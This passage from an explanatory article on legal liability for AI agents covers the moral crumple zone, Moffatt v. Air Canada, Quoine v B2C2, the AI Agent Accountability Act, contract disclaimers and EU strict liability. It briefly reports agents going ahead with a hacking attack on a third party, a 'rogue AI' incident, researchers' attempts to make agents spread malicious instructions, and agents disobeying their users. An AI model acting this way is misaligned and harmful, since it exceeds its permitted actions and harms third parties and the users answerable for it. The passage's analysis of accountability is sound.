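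The researchers were looking for failures and did not measure how often they occur. The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to spread malicious instructions to other agents, even when a researcher hid them in code or a picture. The experiments still show that correctly tracing an agent to its owner can lead to someone who was deceived or harmed.

### The easiest person to find

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but in Elish's moral crumple zone, the human protects the technology and the company behind it. Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, may have deserved some of the blame because her job was to watch the road, but she had not designed the car's software.

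Alice could end up in a similar position. Z can find her through her document, and Company Y's terms state that she is responsible for whatever the agent does. Z might need a lawsuit to find the engineers who decided how the agent would ask for permission. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of an "instinctive temptation to look for a human scapegoat" when an artificial system does harm.

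Identification may also make people harsher. In experiments published in 2005, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein found that people punished identified wrongdoers more severely than unidentified ones for the same act, even when the identification revealed nothing meaningful about the person. The people punished had done something wrong, so the experiments don't show that people would punish an innocent person merely for being easy to find. But the findings are a reason for caution about registries that link an agent to one named principal. Such a registry could reduce the risk by also listing the companies that built the agent and its model, so that Z would start with more than one name.

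### Blaming the chatbot

Companies have also tried to blame the software. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts how Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers in 2022. The chatbot told him, wrongly, that he could pay full price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to give him the discount, and he took the airline to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own words.

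In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, in effect, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay, because the chatbot was part of its website. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the case leaves open whether a company that had taken such care would be liable.

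California has ruled out a similar excuse by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, people and companies that develop, modify or use AI cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. If Z sued in California, Company Y could not argue that the agent acted autonomously, but Z would still have to prove negligence.

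Unpredictability can also help a company when a case depends on what the company knew. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a case from Singapore, a glitch led two trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine, which ran the exchange, wanted to cancel the trades, arguing that B2C2 had known they were a mistake. The court asked what B2C2's programmer had known when writing the program. The programmer had known of no mistake, so the trades stood.

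Those programs followed fixed rules. IMDA points out that an agent may do things its programmer never considered, and a company could then deny knowledge because its agent was unpredictable. The dissenting judge in *Quoine* instead asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have recognised it as a mistake. That test suits AI agents better because it doesn't require a human thought behind every step, though it leaves businesses less sure which deals will stand.

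### A bill about agents that hack

Laws against hacking mostly assume that a person meant to break in. Dickinson Wright explains that the main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. That intention is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to change this, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes how the AI Agent Accountability Act would work:

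- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage.
- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to provide reasonable safeguards, if it knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop either of them.

Whether the first provision makes Alice liable depends on what "recklessly" describes. If it describes the agent's conduct, she might be liable, because the agent recognised the attack as a high-impact action and went ahead. If it describes how she used the agent, she almost certainly isn't. Hawley's explanation favours the second reading. In an article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

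The developer could not avoid responsibility by showing that it did not know this particular agent would attack Z. If it had reason to know that its agents could hack, the dispute would be about its safeguards. The bill therefore focuses on a general danger that developers can test for, and allows a developer to defend itself by showing that it took care.

The bill had not passed by 9 November, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before a new Congress convenes in January 2027. President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge, saying that companies could choose to stop being bound. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

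### Passing the risk to the customer

While legislators try to make AI companies liable, some contracts shift responsibility away from them. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Company Y's terms in the Singapore case similarly place responsibility on Alice.

Such terms may settle whether Y or Alice pays as between themselves, but Z never agreed to them. A contract ordinarily binds only the people who made it, so the terms cannot take away any claim Z has against Y. They might still affect Z indirectly, because IMDA suggests that a disclaimer could count against Y having a duty of care.

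If every company in the chain passes the risk on, the risk ends up with the user, who usually has the least power to refuse it. Singapore already limits some disclaimers, and the working group wants further study of how far disclaimers should be allowed to go. In the United States, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, another bill that has not become law, has a part on "unconscionable liability limitations".

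A contract can't transfer the knowledge needed to answer for the agent's action. Even if Alice had to pay Z's entire loss, she couldn't explain how Company Y tested the agent or why it relied on written instructions.

### Someone to sue before anyone is at fault

The law sometimes lets someone be sued, or binds them to a contract, without first deciding who did wrong. Suppose Alice's agent had merely booked the wrong class. In most US states, she would probably be bound by the booking even if she had never seen it, because the law recognises contracts made through "electronic agents".

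Strict liability goes further by making someone pay for harm whether or not they were careless. The Singapore group discussed a version in which one company compensates the victims first, then recovers money from others in the chain. Company Y, for example, could pay Z and the victims of identity theft, then argue with the model's developer about how to share the cost. Victims would not have to prove which company's decision caused the attack.

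Some members objected that this would discourage care by treating careful and careless companies alike. But although both would have to pay after an attack, the careful company should have fewer attacks to pay for. A more serious worry is that a company can't easily predict or insure against what a general-purpose agent might do, so the group also discussed capping liability and limiting it to particular high-risk uses.

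The European Union is about to apply a form of strict liability to AI. Its expanded Product Liability Directive covers damage from defects in AI systems that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A victim has to show that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. With an agent like Alice's, the argument may therefore shift from who was at fault to whether an assistant that disobeys its user is defective.

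The AI LEAD Act would require a foreign developer to designate an agent for service of process, meaning someone who accepts legal papers on its behalf, before making an AI system available in the United States, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. The attorney general would keep a public register of these agents, and a developer without one could not deploy its systems in the country. If Alice's AI agent ran on a foreign model, an American Z would know where to send its claim against the developer. The person designated to receive it might be a lawyer who had never heard of Alice, and would only have to pass it on.
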